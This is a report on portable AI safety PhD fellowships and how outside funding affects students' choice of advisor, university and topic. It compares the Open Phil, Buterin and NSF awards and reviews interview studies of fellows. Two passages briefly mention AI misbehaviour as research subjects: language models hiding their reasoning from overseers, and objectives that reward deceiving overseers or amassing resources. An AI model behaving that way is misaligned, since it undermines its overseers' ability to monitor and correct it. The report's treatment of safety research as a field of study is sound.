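# Portable AI safety fellowships and the choice of PhD advisor and university

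## What is a portable safety fellowship, and what does it require?

A portable fellowship is an award that a PhD student receives from a body outside the university and keeps when changing advisor or university. The advisor (called a "supervisor" in the UK and much of Europe) is the professor who supervises the student's research. Since 2018, philanthropic funders have offered such awards to students interested in AI safety, which is research that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious or catastrophic harm. The Open Phil AI Fellowship selected fellows between 2018 and 2022. The Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship in AI Existential Safety opened in 2021 and has taken no applications since its November 2025 round. Together, they have supported a few dozen students.

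A student may want to study AI safety in a department where no professor has a grant for it. A portable fellowship removes one reason for a professor to refuse, because the student brings their own funding. How much this helps depends first on the fellowship's terms, which can still restrict the student's topic or country, or require an advisor's signature.

### Who pays a PhD student, and who picks the topic

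Research assistantships are a common way to fund graduate students in US science and engineering. A professor wins a grant and uses it to pay a student to work toward the grant's aims. Most federal support for graduate students takes this form, according to *Graduate Education Funding*, an overview from the Association of American Universities. *Advisor Selection*, a guide for graduate students in one university program, explains that the professor in charge of the funded project typically becomes the student's advisor, because research assistants usually build the project's research into their theses.

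Suppose a professor has a grant to make image-recognition models run on cheaper hardware, and her research assistant wants to study whether language models hide their reasoning from the people overseeing them. The professor may like the idea but be unable to pay for it, because she has promised her funder something else. Being funded through an advisor's grant also helps the student, though. AAU points out that it secures the advisor's interest in the student's research and provides supplies and equipment.

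Other university funding leaves the topic more open. A teaching assistantship pays the student to teach undergraduates, which takes time from research but doesn't tie the student to a professor's project. A university fellowship doesn't either. Traineeships fall in between: a funder makes a block grant to a department or interdisciplinary group, often to build up a particular field, and the group selects the students. Students normally lose all of this funding if they move to another university. It may also run out early, and *Advisor Selection* warns that funding after an initial fellowship or teaching post may come as a research assistantship. A student can therefore start out free to choose a topic and lose that freedom in the second or third year.

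An outside fellowship goes to a named student. AAU describes it as money the student can use at any school. The student can indeed choose the university, but outside funders often set conditions on the topic or advisor.

Universities also differ in when a student gets an advisor. A US department usually admits students to its PhD program as a whole and lets them settle on an advisor during the first year, in some fields after rotations, which are short trial periods with several professors. In practice, students may have less freedom than this suggests. In computer science at the University of Washington, new students start with a temporary advisor who typically asked to work with them and may have recruited them. Most stay with that advisor, though switching carries no stigma in the department. In much of continental Europe, a professor instead hires the student, often as a salaried employee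 on an advertised project, so admission, advisor and topic are settled together. Three entries in Open Philanthropy's announcement of its 2022 fellows illustrate this difference, though they are too few to establish a general pattern. Cynthia Chen, about to start at ETH Zurich, already had a named supervisor, Andreas Krause, while the entries for Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, about to start at Berkeley, list no advisor.

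A student with outside money can often enroll at a US department first and look for a willing professor afterward. Under the hiring model, a particular professor has to agree before the student can start, no matter who pays.

Students can change advisors later in both systems, but those without portable money usually have to work out who will pay them. Caltech's *Change of Advisor Request* (2023) has a box for whether the new advisor will provide the stipend. The University of Pennsylvania's *Choosing a Dissertation Advisor* advises students to find out whether their funding may change under a new advisor. Some universities provide temporary funding during the change. Under MIT's *Guaranteed Transitional Support*, a student who leaves an advisor receives uninterrupted funding for up to one semester without having to prove a conflict. A semester is enough time to look for another professor,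 but the new professor must then find the money for the rest of the degree.

### Three tests of portability

Funders use the word "portable" loosely. This report asks whether students can use the award at a university of their choice, both at the start and after a later transfer, and whether they keep it if they change advisor or topic. An award can be much more portable in one of these respects than in another.

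None of the tests concerns admission. A fellowship pays for a place that a department has already decided to offer. NSF's *Graduate Research Fellowship Program Administrative Guide* (2024) states that fellows are responsible for arranging their own admission. A fellow who wants to follow a sympathetic professor to another university must be admitted there like any other applicant.

### The Open Phil AI Fellowship

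Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, ran the less restrictive of the two safety programs. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021) invited current and incoming PhD students in AI and machine learning to apply by the end of October, months before most incoming students would hear from universities. The award paid a $40,000 stipend each year, tuition and fees, and $10,000 for travel, equipment and other research costs. It lasted up to five years and could be renewed.

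The earlier rounds had much the same terms. Rutgers GradFund's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, a listing from the 2019 round, gives the same amounts, with funding through the fifth year of the PhD. UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020) adds that payment began in the year of selection, so a student selected in the third year would get three years of support. The totals in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021) work out to roughly $230,000 to $290,000 per fellow for the classes of 2019 to 2021.

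The program was open to students interested in any research topic within AI, according to the 2020 notice at UCSB GradPost. Open Philanthropy said fellows had a "broad mandate" to work out which kinds of research were most valuable and to act on their own judgment. It screened applicants for interest in the long-term effects of AI (choosing four of 397 in 2021), then left the research to the fellows. A fellow could presumably have kept the funding while spending all five years on ordinary machine learning.

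The 2021 call has no advisor condition. It also has no rule about moving to another university, although individual award letters may have said more. Fellows could start at a wide range of universities, and the 2022 class included students in the US, the UK, Switzerland and Germany. Bergal also encouraged students who already had funding to apply if the mission and the community appealed to them. This makes the program's effect harder to estimate, because a fellow who already had a stipend and a free choice of topic might have done the same research without the fellowship.

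### The Buterin fellowship

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that funds work on catastrophic risks from technology. Its PhD fellowship is named after Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. The institute funds a defined kind of research, whereas Open Philanthropy selected people and trusted their judgment.

*Future of Life Fellowships Announcement* (2021), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, describes the program at launch, when it was open only to people starting a PhD in 2022. Within weeks, the Future of Life Institute also opened it to existing students who would otherwise have no funding for such research, and that remains the rule. The program initially overlapped with Open Philanthropy's, and the two funders split the cost of five of the eleven students in Open Philanthropy's 2022 class.

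According to Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*, the award covers tuition and fees for five years of the PhD, with a possible extension. The institute pays a stipend of $40,000 a year at universities in the US, the UK and Canada, and adjusts it to local conditions elsewhere. Fellows also get a $10,000 fund for research costs such as travel and computing, which CHAI described in 2021 as $10,000 a year. According to ResearchConnect's *Applications Open for 2026 Vitalik Buterin PhD and Postdoctoral Fellowships*, host universities can be anywhere in the world.

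Two smaller benefits relate directly to the choice of university. The institute refunds short-listed applicants' application fees for up to five PhD programs, and in the first round it also invited them to a session about places in academia where they could do this work. Applicants receive both benefits before they enroll, when choosing a sympathetic advisor is easiest. The fellowship thus encourages fellows to choose professors who already favor safety research at least as much as it helps students bring the subject to professors who do not.

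The restriction on topic is real, though fairly roomy. The Future of Life Institute defines an existential catastrophe as one that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, for instance through extinction. A fellow may analyze how AI could cause such a catastrophe, or do technical research that could reduce the risk to a very low level. The institute's examples include:

- interpretability (working out what happens inside a trained model) and verification, to the extent that they help predict whether a system would become dangerous in new situations
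- methods for giving AI systems objectives that do not reward deceiving their overseers or amassing resources
- protecting advanced AI technology against cyberattack

The program does not automatically cover work such as preventing collisions between autonomous vehicles or making AI systems more capable in general, for example by improving generative models. Such work qualifies only if it is part of a coherent plan to reduce existential risk.

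The second exclusion matters a good deal for students with mainstream advisors, because much of machine learning research aims to make models more capable. A Buterin fellow cannot join such an advisor's main project and keep the award. This gives the student a reason to hold out for a safety topic. It also rules out the easiest compromise with a professor who would rather have help on existing work, though an Open Phil fellow could have accepted that compromise.

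Fellows also agree to donate half of their gross pay to a mutually acceptable charity if, within two years of finishing, they join a company that the institute regards as racing to build artificial general intelligence without pushing for strong binding regulation. The institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as such companies.

### The advisor-confirmation rule

*Welcome to apply the 2024 Vitalik Buterin Fellowships in AI*, a notice that reproduces the call for that year, lists three conditions for the institute's funding. A PhD program must accept the student, the student must work on AI existential safety research, and the student must have an advisor "who can confirm to us that they will support the student's work" in that area. The third condition bears most directly on the choice of advisor.

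If a student has several advisors, every one of them must confirm. First-year students need only what the call describes as an "existence proof". In a department where students rotate between professors during the first year, confirmation from one of those professors is enough. A student who later changes advisor needs the new advisor's confirmation to keep the fellowship. To stay eligible, each fellow must also send a progress report of about one page by July 1 every year.

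If a student has several advisors, each of them must give the required confirmation. Co-advising is a natural arrangement for a safety student in a mainstream department, because one professor can know the safety literature while the other has the laboratory, the computers or the standing in the field. Silent tolerance from the second professor is not enough under this rule, and either professor can block the funding by declining to confirm.

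By contrast, the first-year exception lets a student enter a US department with one willing professor and still spend time with others, and perhaps persuade one of them. It does little for a student hired directly by a European professor, because that student has an advisor from the first day.

The Buterin award conditionally passes the test for a change of advisor. A fellow can keep the funding if the new advisor is a professor who will vouch for the research. This allows a fellow to leave an unsympathetic advisor for a sympathetic one, but a fellow who switches for another reason, for example to work with the best person for some technical method, would lose the funding if that professor refused to vouch for the research.

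The rule requires little of the advisor, who does not have to work on safety, know the field or change any research plan. A professor who thinks the subject is marginal but is willing to let a student pursue it could sign honestly. The rule secures what this report calls permission, which means the advisor lets the fellow do safety research but does not have to change the advisor's own work. It does not require steering, in which the fellow causes the advisor's own research to move toward safety. A funder can do little to check whether professors mean what they sign. The institute asks for more in its postdoctoral fellowship, where a mentor at the host institution must commit in writing to supporting the fellow, including access to office space and a welcome into the local research community.

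Under this rule, students without an advisor willing to support safety research cannot keep the money, so any survey of Buterin fellows would find that nearly all of them had such an advisor. That finding would be weak evidence about whether the fellowship had changed any professor's mind.

Students already in a PhD must also explain in their research statement how the fellowship would enable their safety research, either by letting them continue when no other funding is available or by letting them switch into the area. This tests whether the fellowship would make a difference to their research in a way that Open Philanthropy's call did not. It also covers students on a professor's grant who want to change topic, for whom portable money should matter most.

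There is almost no public record of fellows transferring between universities. Between August and October 2026, the Future of Life Institute changed its entry for one fellow, Yawen Duan, from Cambridge and the class of 2023 to Oxford and the class of 2026. The change could reflect a transfer, a new award or a corrected record, and the list includes no explanation.

### The NSF fellowship as a comparison

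The usual model of a portable award is the Graduate Research Fellowship of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic science outside medicine. The fellowship has supported more than 70,000 students since it began in 1952, so researchers have had far more fellows to study than the safety programs can offer.

Under the current NSF call, for awards starting in 2027, each fellow receives $37,000 a year for three years, which the fellow may spread over a five-year period. The university receives $16,000 for each of those years in place of tuition and fees, and must cover any tuition above that amount. There is no separate research fund. NSF announces awards in early April, after most US departments have made their offers and shortly before the customary April 15 deadline for accepting them. A new fellow can therefore still take the award into account when choosing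 among offers, including offers from universities other than the one named in the application.

NSF describes the fellowship as portable and allows transfers to another university after the first fellowship year. A shorter NSF guide says that fellows may request a transfer at any point in the year, but this probably refers to when they can file the form. All the universities must be in the US. Only US citizens, nationals and permanent residents can apply, which excludes many of the international students whom the Buterin program accepts.

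NSF's call requires nothing like the Buterin confirmation. NSF does not consider a professor's attitude to AI safety, and a fellow can change advisor without asking the agency to approve the new one. The advisor still has some administrative duties. A faculty advisor or a program administrator verifies the fellow's progress each year, and Georgia Tech's *2026 GT GRFP Admin Guide* reports that the advisor must now also certify that the student has a development plan and reviews it annually.

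Fellows must start in the major field they named in their application. After the first year they may propose a change of major field, which requires NSF's approval under the agency's 2024 guide. Georgia Tech tells its fellows that the new program must also remain eligible. A student who moved from computer vision to AI safety would not be changing major field, because computer science is a single major field with artificial intelligence, machine learning and computer vision as subfields. Students of AI policy have less freedom in choosing a topic, because NSF excludes research that sets out to influence or advocate for specific policies.

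The table sets the three awards side by side.

| | Open Phil AI Fellowship | Buterin PhD Fellowship | NSF Graduate Research Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the university? | Yes, in the US or Europe; no transfer rule in the 2021 call | Yes, anywhere in the world | Yes, within the US; transfer after the first fellowship year |
| Change advisor? | No condition in the 2021 call | Yes, if the new advisor confirms support | Yes, without NSF's approval |
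| Change topic? | Yes, within AI | Yes, within AI existential safety | Yes, within a major field; a new field only after the first year |
| Years of support | Through the fifth year of the PhD, renewal possible | Five, extension possible | Three, over a five-year period |
| Yearly stipend | $40,000 | $40,000 in the US, UK and Canada | $37,000 |

The NSF award gives the student the most freedom from an advisor, but for the shortest time. A PhD in computer science commonly takes five years or more, so an NSF fellow needs at least two years of other support, which may well be a research assistantship with the same advisor. A Buterin fellow is funded for a full five-year degree but must keep to safety research and keep an advisor who endorses it. The Open Phil fellowship, which no longer selects new classes, was the most generous of the three on these terms.

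### What a student can apply for in late 2026

The Future of Life Institute is not taking applications for the Buterin program in fall 2026 while it reassesses the program's direction, and it has given no date for a decision. The last application deadline was November 21, 2025. The institute has also paused the program's sister award, the *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowship*, which has the same financial terms. A student applying now for a PhD that starts in 2027 therefore can't count on either of the two programs that made portable safety funding a distinct category.

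The closest comparable award comes from the Cooperative AI Foundation, a UK charity that funds research on cooperation and conflict among AI systems and people. It pays up to $40,000 a year for living costs, plus any tuition, at any accredited university worldwide. The foundation renews the award each year for the whole PhD as long as the research stays on cooperative AI, even if the project departs from the original proposal. The first round closed in October 2024. Granted AI's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2026*, an aggregator's listing, gives November 16, 2025 as the deadline for the next round.

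This fellowship does reasonably well on university and topic, but it covers only one part of AI safety, and it tops up existing support instead of replacing it. In the foundation's example, a student with a $25,000 stipend would receive another $15,000. If the $25,000 came from a professor's grant, the student would have more money but would presumably still owe the professor the same work.

Open Philanthropy has also made individual grants for graduate study through its career-development program, under different rules from the AI Fellowship's. By default, it does not let grantees hold another award for the same expenses. It also asks them to report research and teaching assistantships, which it considers case by case.

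The NSF fellowship continues, but fewer students can get it. In 2025, NSF cut awards sharply and the winners were more concentrated in computer science, according to *ICYMI* from the Consortium of Social Science Associations (COSSA). NSF (2026) announced a return to 2,500 offers for 2026, from nearly 14,000 applicants. Under the current call, NSF expects only 1,500 new fellows, whereas an earlier call, *Graduate Research Fellowship Program (GRFP)*, promised at least 2,500 a year. Computer science applications are due on October 20, 2026. The call lists artificial intelligence as a subfield under every major field, so choosing that subject is no obstacle to applying.

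A change in who may apply matters more for the choice of advisor. In September 2025, 47 days before the first deadlines in some fields, NSF announced that it would no longer accept applications from second-year PhD students. FABBS, a federation of behavioral and brain science societies, objected in *NSF Makes Late Changes to GRFP Solicitation* (2025) that this punished students who had followed the common advice to wait a year before applying. The current call keeps the exclusion, and graduate students can now apply only once, in the first year of their first graduate program, when many will have only a temporary advisor. A student who learns in the second year that an advisor will not support safety research can no longer apply to NSF for funding to leave. The Buterin award, which explicitly paid for a switch into the field, is also unavailable because the program is on hold.

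## How does outside money give a student leverage?

A professor who supervises a PhD student spends money and time, and usually gives up the chance to supervise somebody else. A portable fellowship reduces only the money spent. Whether this changes the professor's decision about accepting the student depends on how much the time and the lost chance matter to the professor, and on who would have paid for the student without the fellowship.

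### The advisor's choice as an inequality

Suppose an advisor has room for one more student, and a particular student asks to join her group to work on a safety project. She should accept if

V + M − A ≥ N

with every quantity in dollars a year:

- V is the project's value to the advisor. It includes papers, ideas, help with the group's other work and her own interest in the answer. It can be negative if she thinks the project would embarrass the group.
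- M is the money she saves by taking this student instead of the next-best one, valued by what she could do with it.
- A is the cost of her attention, including meetings, reading drafts and learning an unfamiliar literature.
- N is the value of the next-best student, after subtracting the attention that student would need.

M is zero if the advisor's grant would have to pay either student, and positive if only the safety student brings a fellowship. The inequality is useful for separating what a fellowship changes from what it doesn't, even though professors don't actually do this calculation and an interesting project has no market price.

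Without a fellowship, an advisor who wants to take on a student also needs enough uncommitted money to pay for one, and her funder must allow her to spend it on the student's topic. A fellowship removes both constraints because the advisor no longer has to pay. It doesn't give her more time or make her more interested in AI safety.

M can be smaller than the cost of a research assistant. An advisor with no grant money saves nothing by taking a fellow, since she could not have hired anyone. She may well accept the fellow anyway, because her alternative is an empty place and N is low. An advisor with a hardware grant saves money, but she must spend the savings on hardware research. If she already has more hardware money than she can use well, the savings are worth little to her.

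### What a research assistant costs

MIT calculated that, at fiscal year 2025 rates, an advisor would pay $14,325 for a research assistant over the summer and $36,830 in each of two terms, or about $88,000 a year. Of that, $52,000 is the stipend, $28,000 is tuition and $8,000 is a 10% fee. These figures apply to students on off-campus projects. On-campus projects may carry 59% overhead, a charge for buildings and administration, instead of the 10% fee. If MIT applied that rate to the stipend alone, the total would be about $111,000.

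Funding a student can cost less at a public university. UNC Computer Science's *Student Compensation* (2023) puts the cost at $65,879 for twelve months in 2023–24, before overhead. This includes about $43,000 for pay, $6,000 for health insurance and other benefits, and $12,000 for tuition and fees. The rest is a computer services charge.

A half-time research assistant at the University of California earns between $3,174 and $4,480 a month from October 2026, according to the university's *Graduate Student Researcher Fiscal Year Salary Scale*. UC Irvine's *Full Time Remission Chart 2026 2027* (2025) lists another $23,682 in tuition, fees and health insurance for a California resident. Twelve months at these rates would cost roughly $62,000 to $77,000 before overhead. Remission of nonresident tuition is worth another $15,102, according to the University of California's *ASE Compensation Fact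 Sheet* (2026). If the advisor's grant has to cover that charge, an award that pays full tuition saves the advisor more on an international student than on a Californian.

A fellowship may not cover the whole cost, however. According to Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026*, the Buterin award pays the stipend set by the student's own program, up to $40,000. At MIT's 2025 rate, someone else would have to pay the remaining $12,000 a year. Under an older policy, Penn Engineering's *Graduate PhD External Fellowship Policies*, the school covers such a gap in the first year if it funds that year, and the advisor covers it after that. An advisor in this position still needs some money that she can spend on a safety student, so budget and scope still constrain her, but to a lesser extent.

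### Three advisors

The following example uses MIT's $88,000 for M and invented numbers for everything else. Each advisor has a grant for ordinary machine learning that cannot pay for safety research. Supervising the student would take attention that each advisor values at $40,000 (A), and each values the next-best student at $60,000 (N). The advisors differ only in how much they value the safety project. Amounts are in thousands of dollars a year.

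| Advisor | V | Without the fellowship (V − A) | With the fellowship (V + M − A) | Does the fellowship change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interested, but no safety grant | 110 | 70: wants the student, cannot pay | 158: accepts | Yes |
| Indifferent | 40 | 0: refuses | 88: accepts | Yes |
| Opposed | −40 | −80: refuses | 8: refuses | No |

The interested advisor would accept even if the fellowship saved her nothing, because $70,000 exceeds $60,000. She only needed someone to pay for work outside her grant. The indifferent advisor accepts because of the saving and would refuse if it were worth less than $60,000 to him. The opposed advisor would need a saving of $140,000, which is more than a research assistant costs even with MIT's full overhead.

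The student's leverage is at most the amount by which an advisor's total exceeds N, which is $98,000 for the interested advisor and $28,000 for the indifferent one. The student can use this margin to ask for more of the advisor's time (which raises A) or for a project that is less useful to the group (which lowers V). The indifferent advisor's margin would soon run out, so he might let the student work on safety and meet once a month, but refuse if the student also wanted close supervision in a subject the advisor would have to learn.

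The student's share of the margin depends on their alternatives. If no other professor is willing, the indifferent advisor can offer the bare minimum and expect the student to take it. He grants permission because the student costs him little, so the bargain gives him no reason to change his own research.

### When the student can bargain

Before admission, students can compare universities and turn one down without abandoning any work. In the European hiring model, the professor who chooses the student would otherwise pay the salary, so a fellowship directly saves that professor money. In a US department that admits students as a group, the saving may go to someone other than the people who choose.

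The university may have its own financial interest, which can differ from the advisor's. MIT charges a grant 45% of tuition for a research assistant and subsidizes the rest, but offers no such subsidy for fellowships. At 2025 rates, a fellowship that pays full tuition therefore brings MIT about $34,000 a year more than a research assistantship. The NSF award pays $16,000 in place of tuition, about $12,000 less than MIT would collect from the advisor's grant. The financial benefit to a university can therefore vary considerably with the award, though admissions committees may never look at these figures.

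The MIT Graduate Student Union's *MIT can afford to give grad workers a living wage but chooses not to* puts MIT's tuition income from students with external fellowships at $59.3 million. This suggests that outside fellowships are a substantial source of revenue at one leading university. However, the union was arguing for higher pay, and the figure is total income, so it doesn't show what MIT gained compared with employing the same students as research assistants.

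Once a student is in a department, there is less competition for an advisor, mostly from other students already admitted. The advisor now considers the cost of the years ahead. If the department pays for the first year and the advisor for the next four, a research assistant would cost her about $350,000 at MIT's rates. A fellowship with four years left can cover most of that.

A student's leverage depends partly on when the university lets them use the award. Under Penn Engineering's *PhD Fellowship Policies (External)*, a student must start using an outside fellowship on receiving it. If a first-year student wins a three-year NSF award when the school has already promised to fund that year, the first year of the award saves the school money, and the student has only two years left to offer an advisor. Under Harvard Griffin GSAS's *External Awards*, by contrast, a student can live on the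 outside award and defer up to one year of Harvard's support.

Later in the PhD, the student can threaten to leave. A fellow who leaves takes the fellowship with them, whereas a research assistant's grant money stays with the advisor, who can use it to hire a replacement. In the example, the indifferent advisor would lose his $28,000 margin if he had to replace the fellow with the next-best student, so he has some reason to compromise. An advisor who dislikes the project might be relieved to see the student go, in which case the fellowship would help the student leave but give them no influence over the advisor.

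The threat to leave also requires another professor who would accept the student and, for a Buterin fellow, confirm support for the research. The threat weakens over time. A new advisor gains a lot from a student with four funded years left, but a student with one funded year left may bring one year of savings and two years of future costs. A later move also means abandoning more unfinished work. The student's bargaining power is therefore greatest early in the PhD, when the student knows least about the advisor.

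### What the student would have had anyway

The leverage a student gains from a fellowship depends on counterfactual funding, the support the student would have had without the fellowship. A $40,000 stipend leaves the student only slightly better off financially if the university would have paid almost as much.

Universities often withdraw their own money when a student brings outside funding. At Harvard's graduate school, a student can keep the first $4,000 of outside funding on top of the standard package, and anything above that replaces Harvard's money dollar for dollar. If Harvard's package was at least as large as the award, a $40,000 award would raise the student's income by $4,000 and save Harvard $36,000. Yale's *External Fellowships and Combined Award Policy* also replaces Yale's stipend with the outside one, but offers a limited combined award as an incentive. Penn Engineering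 pays a one-time supplement of $3,000. Harvard Medical School's *Fellowship Incentive Policy* acknowledges that outside awards benefit both the school and the dissertation advisor, but the school paused its student bonus in July 2025.

Some universities even require students to apply for outside funding. Columbia GSAS's *External Fellowship Policy* requires doctoral students to do so at least once in their first four years. This is sensible for the university, but it weakens each student's position if many students win fellowships. M is the saving compared with the next-best student, so if that student also has a fellowship of similar value, M is close to zero and the indifferent advisor in the example goes back to refusing.

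A student whose income rises less may still gain as much freedom. For example, two students might have universities that withdraw exactly as much money as the fellowship provides, leaving their incomes unchanged. The first would otherwise have held a university fellowship with no restriction on topic, so she gains little beyond the ability to take the money elsewhere. The second would otherwise have worked as a research assistant on a professor's hardware project. He no longer has to do that work, and the professor can spend the salary on someone else. A funder that looked only at income would miss the benefits to both students.

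In many cases, the department would have covered part of the student's cost. If it would have covered half in the worked example, the fellowship saves the advisor $44,000 instead of $88,000. The interested advisor still accepts, because she never needed the saving. The indifferent advisor refuses, because his total falls from 88 to 44, below the 60 he could get from the next-best student. Guaranteed departmental support therefore weakens a fellowship's influence most with professors who need a financial reason to take a safety student.

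The Future of Life Institute tries to address this with a funding test for existing PhD students. It rightly asks about funding for safety research, since a student can have a secure salary and still be unable to spend any paid time on safety. The rule is looser for incoming students, although strong applicants to leading US departments usually receive a funding offer with admission.

### Romer's case for giving students the money

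The economist Paul Romer made a more ambitious case for portable fellowships, unrelated to AI safety. He argued in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* (2001; working paper 2000) that the US government was subsidizing companies' demand for scientists without checking whether universities would train more of them. If the number of scientists is fixed, the subsidy only raises their wages.

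Romer attributed part of the problem to how universities pay graduate students. Among students who relied mainly on federal support, the share with research assistantships rose from 55% in 1980 to 63% in 1995, while the share with fellowships stayed at about 10%. He thought science departments trained people for academic careers as a side effect of producing research. Business and law schools depend more on tuition, so they have to offer something their students want to buy.

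Romer proposed fellowships of $20,000 a year for three years, usable in any field of natural science or engineering and at any institution. About 16,700 students would start each year, at a total cost of roughly $1 billion a year. He expected universities to create new programs to attract these students and their funding. He also suggested choosing recipients at random from a group of promising high school students, so that researchers could compare their later careers with those of similar students who weren't offered a fellowship. Neither safety program selected its fellows this way, which makes the programs' effects much harder to measure.

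Part of the argument also applies to research topics. In a later comment that Time republished, Romer wrote that portable fellowships put students in control and let them choose "perhaps entirely new areas". AI safety was such an area when the first safety fellowships began. A student with portable money could study it before any government agency had a grant program for it and before the student's professor had won a grant.

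The competition between universities carries over less well to safety fellowships, because it depends on the number of fellows. Romer compared his fellows to the paying customers of a professional school, who collectively can influence what the school teaches. His plan would have supported 50,000 fellows at a time, while the few dozen safety fellows were spread over many universities. One fellow may persuade a professor to supervise a thesis, but a department is unlikely to hire a new professor to attract one student.

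Supervision is also harder to expand than teaching. A university can meet demand for a new master's program by hiring lecturers and adding classes, but it can't meet demand for a particular well-known professor that way. Romer assumed that his fellowships would come on top of existing support for graduate students. If a university instead withdraws a dollar of its own support for each dollar the student brings, the outside funder is partly paying for the university's other plans. Romer had noticed this problem in grants to companies, citing research by Scott Wallsten that found firms using government money in place of their own.

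Romer also mentioned the objection that academic science depends on graduate students working as apprentices to established researchers. He said prominent scientists would defend this view in private but rarely in print. If that view is right, an advisor who accepts an independent fellow saves a salary but loses an apprentice, whose help could easily be worth more than the salary for some projects. In the inequality, this loss appears as a low V for a safety project that does nothing for the advisor's own research.

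### Can funded students get the best supervision?

Advocates of safety scholarships sometimes make the stronger claim that students with their own funding can secure both the best supervisor at the best university and the greatest freedom in their research. This is true only if good professors are turning students away for lack of money, the students have no equally useful funding from elsewhere, and the professors are willing to give good supervision in return for the saving. The students also need more than one acceptable offer to be able to bargain.

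Outside money most plausibly gives a student leverage over what they research, because it removes the obligation to work on a grant. The case is weaker for the choice of university. Outside funding can help when a department has more good applicants than it can fund, but the department must still want to admit the student. The case is weakest for the quality of supervision, since the most sought-after professors may be short of time rather than money.

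If the interested advisor becomes famous, her attention is scarcer, so A rises from 40 to 100. More strong students apply to her, so N rises from 60 to 90. She has several grants and too little time to use them well, so the $88,000 she saves is worth only $30,000 to her. She still values the safety project at 110, so her total is 110 + 30 − 100 = 40, well short of 90, and she turns the student down. If she could make full use of the $88,000, the total would be 98 and she would narrowly accept. The disagreement about the bargaining claim is largely about which of these two situations is more common among top advisors.

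*How to do a PhD in AI safety*, an advice post by a PhD student, fits the first situation better. It lists supervision among the meetings in which the other person is "doing you a favour", and recommends preparing an agenda for each one. It also recommends framing projects to suit senior academics' tastes, so that they want to help. This is only one student's advice, but it suggests that funding alone isn't enough to get a professor's attention.

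The same post urges students to develop a research agenda that differs from their advisor's. That may well be good for the research, but it makes the advisor's time harder to secure. The further the student moves from what the advisor knows, the more effort each meeting takes and the less the results help the advisor's other work. A student can use a fellowship to gain either independence from the advisor's agenda or more of the advisor's time, but will often have to give up some of one to get the other.

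Supporters can reply that funders would back students who choose professors already interested in safety, so nobody has to buy a reluctant professor's attention. This is a good reply, since a fellowship works best in that case, but it makes the claim more modest, because the student gets good supervision from the professor's interest in the subject and the money only removes an obstacle. There may also be too few such professors. *How to turn money into AI safety?* welcomed the new fellowships for students but suspected that academia could remain a bottleneck even if some parts of it became more receptive. If a handful of interested professors already supervise as many students as they can manage, funding more students will only increase competition for those places.

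Money can indirectly get a student some extra supervision and advice. An advisor might spend the savings on a postdoctoral researcher who takes over part of the daily supervision in her group. A fellow can use a travel budget to visit safety researchers elsewhere for specialist advice that the official advisor cannot give. Both take a while to arrange, and the grant's scope may limit spending on a postdoctoral researcher.

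A direct test would be to ask professors who turned away safety students whether they would have accepted them with full outside funding. If most said yes, funders could increase safety supervision by paying for more students. If most said they had no time, funders would do better to pay for more supervisors.

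## What do studies of other PhD fellowships show?

Without such a survey, the best evidence comes from fellowships outside AI safety. Researchers have interviewed a small number of engineering students about how outside money changed their dealings with advisors. Others have followed thousands of NSF fellows and compared them with applicants who narrowly missed the award. The interviews cover the choice of advisor and project, but they can't show how common any experience is. The NSF comparison is large enough to measure average effects, but it mostly covers degrees, jobs and publications.

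### Choosing and leaving an advisor

In fall 2019, a research team interviewed 23 PhD students from four engineering departments at a selective public university in the US, and it published the results in 2025. Each student had received more than half of their funding from a fellowship for at least one semester. Eighteen had relied mainly on external fellowships and eight on university fellowships; three students held both kinds and are counted in both groups. The team interviewed no advisors, and no research assistants for comparison, so the findings are the students' own accounts of what the money did for them.

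Five students said that a multi-year external award at the start of the PhD had widened their choice of advisor. One of them, Keysha, spoke of "the luxury of choosing whichever professor" because she already had funding. The researchers thought she was probably overestimating her options, since a professor still has to agree to take a student.

It is also unclear how much the award widened Keysha's choice. The students in the study generally worked in well-funded groups, and they mostly expected that an advisor's grant would have paid for them without a fellowship. Their alternative was a research assistantship, perhaps with the same professor.

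Some students had an advisor before they had funding. Four students believed they had received a university fellowship in their first year because they already had a relationship with a professor there. If a funder later found that such students were well matched with their advisors, it would be wrong to credit the fellowship for the match.

Two of the 23 students, Avery and Nadia, used an external award to leave an advisor. Avery described working 60 hours a week for a professor who told her she wasn't working enough and who had never graduated a female PhD student. When she told him she was leaving, he said she should give up her fellowship, because he believed he was responsible for it. She refused and took the money with her.

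Avery also said that winning the award had given her the self-respect to see that she deserved better treatment. This recognition helped her decide to leave, and the money made leaving affordable, but it isn't possible to tell from the interviews how much each contributed. A less prestigious award with the same stipend might have helped her less.

Avery left because of how her advisor treated her. The researchers describe no student who changed advisor to change topic, which is the kind of move a safety fellowship is meant to allow. Her case is good evidence that portable money can get a student out of a bad situation, but only indirect evidence about students whose advisors treat them well but dislike their research interests.

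Three other students stayed where they were but felt they could leave if things got worse. One of them, Hannah, said her funder was adamant that the money would follow her, even to another university or a national laboratory. An advisor who knows a student can leave might treat that student better, but without interviews with advisors, we can't tell whether any of them did.

A few students would not have done a PhD in the US without their award. Malik and Jamal said they went to graduate school only because they had won external fellowships, and Nadia, an international student, could not otherwise have studied in the country. *Funding the U.S. Scientific Training Ecosystem* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which uses data on nearly all US STEM PhD graduates since 1950, suggests that one more government-funded trainee leads to roughly one more PhD. That estimate covers government support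 in general, so it may not hold for a small private fellowship whose winners already have offers from several departments. If it does hold, the funder is partly paying for an additional researcher, whether or not the fellowship changes that person's bargaining power.

### Saying no to an advisor, and being left alone

Some students used their fellowships to do things their advisors disliked. Melissa took internships and said of her advisor's objections to her summer plans that "he can't tell me not to because he doesn't pay for me anyway." Malik worked remotely and took vacation days. Sophia, however, found her advisor more willing to pay for international conferences and a bioinformatics consultant because the advisor was not covering her salary or tuition.

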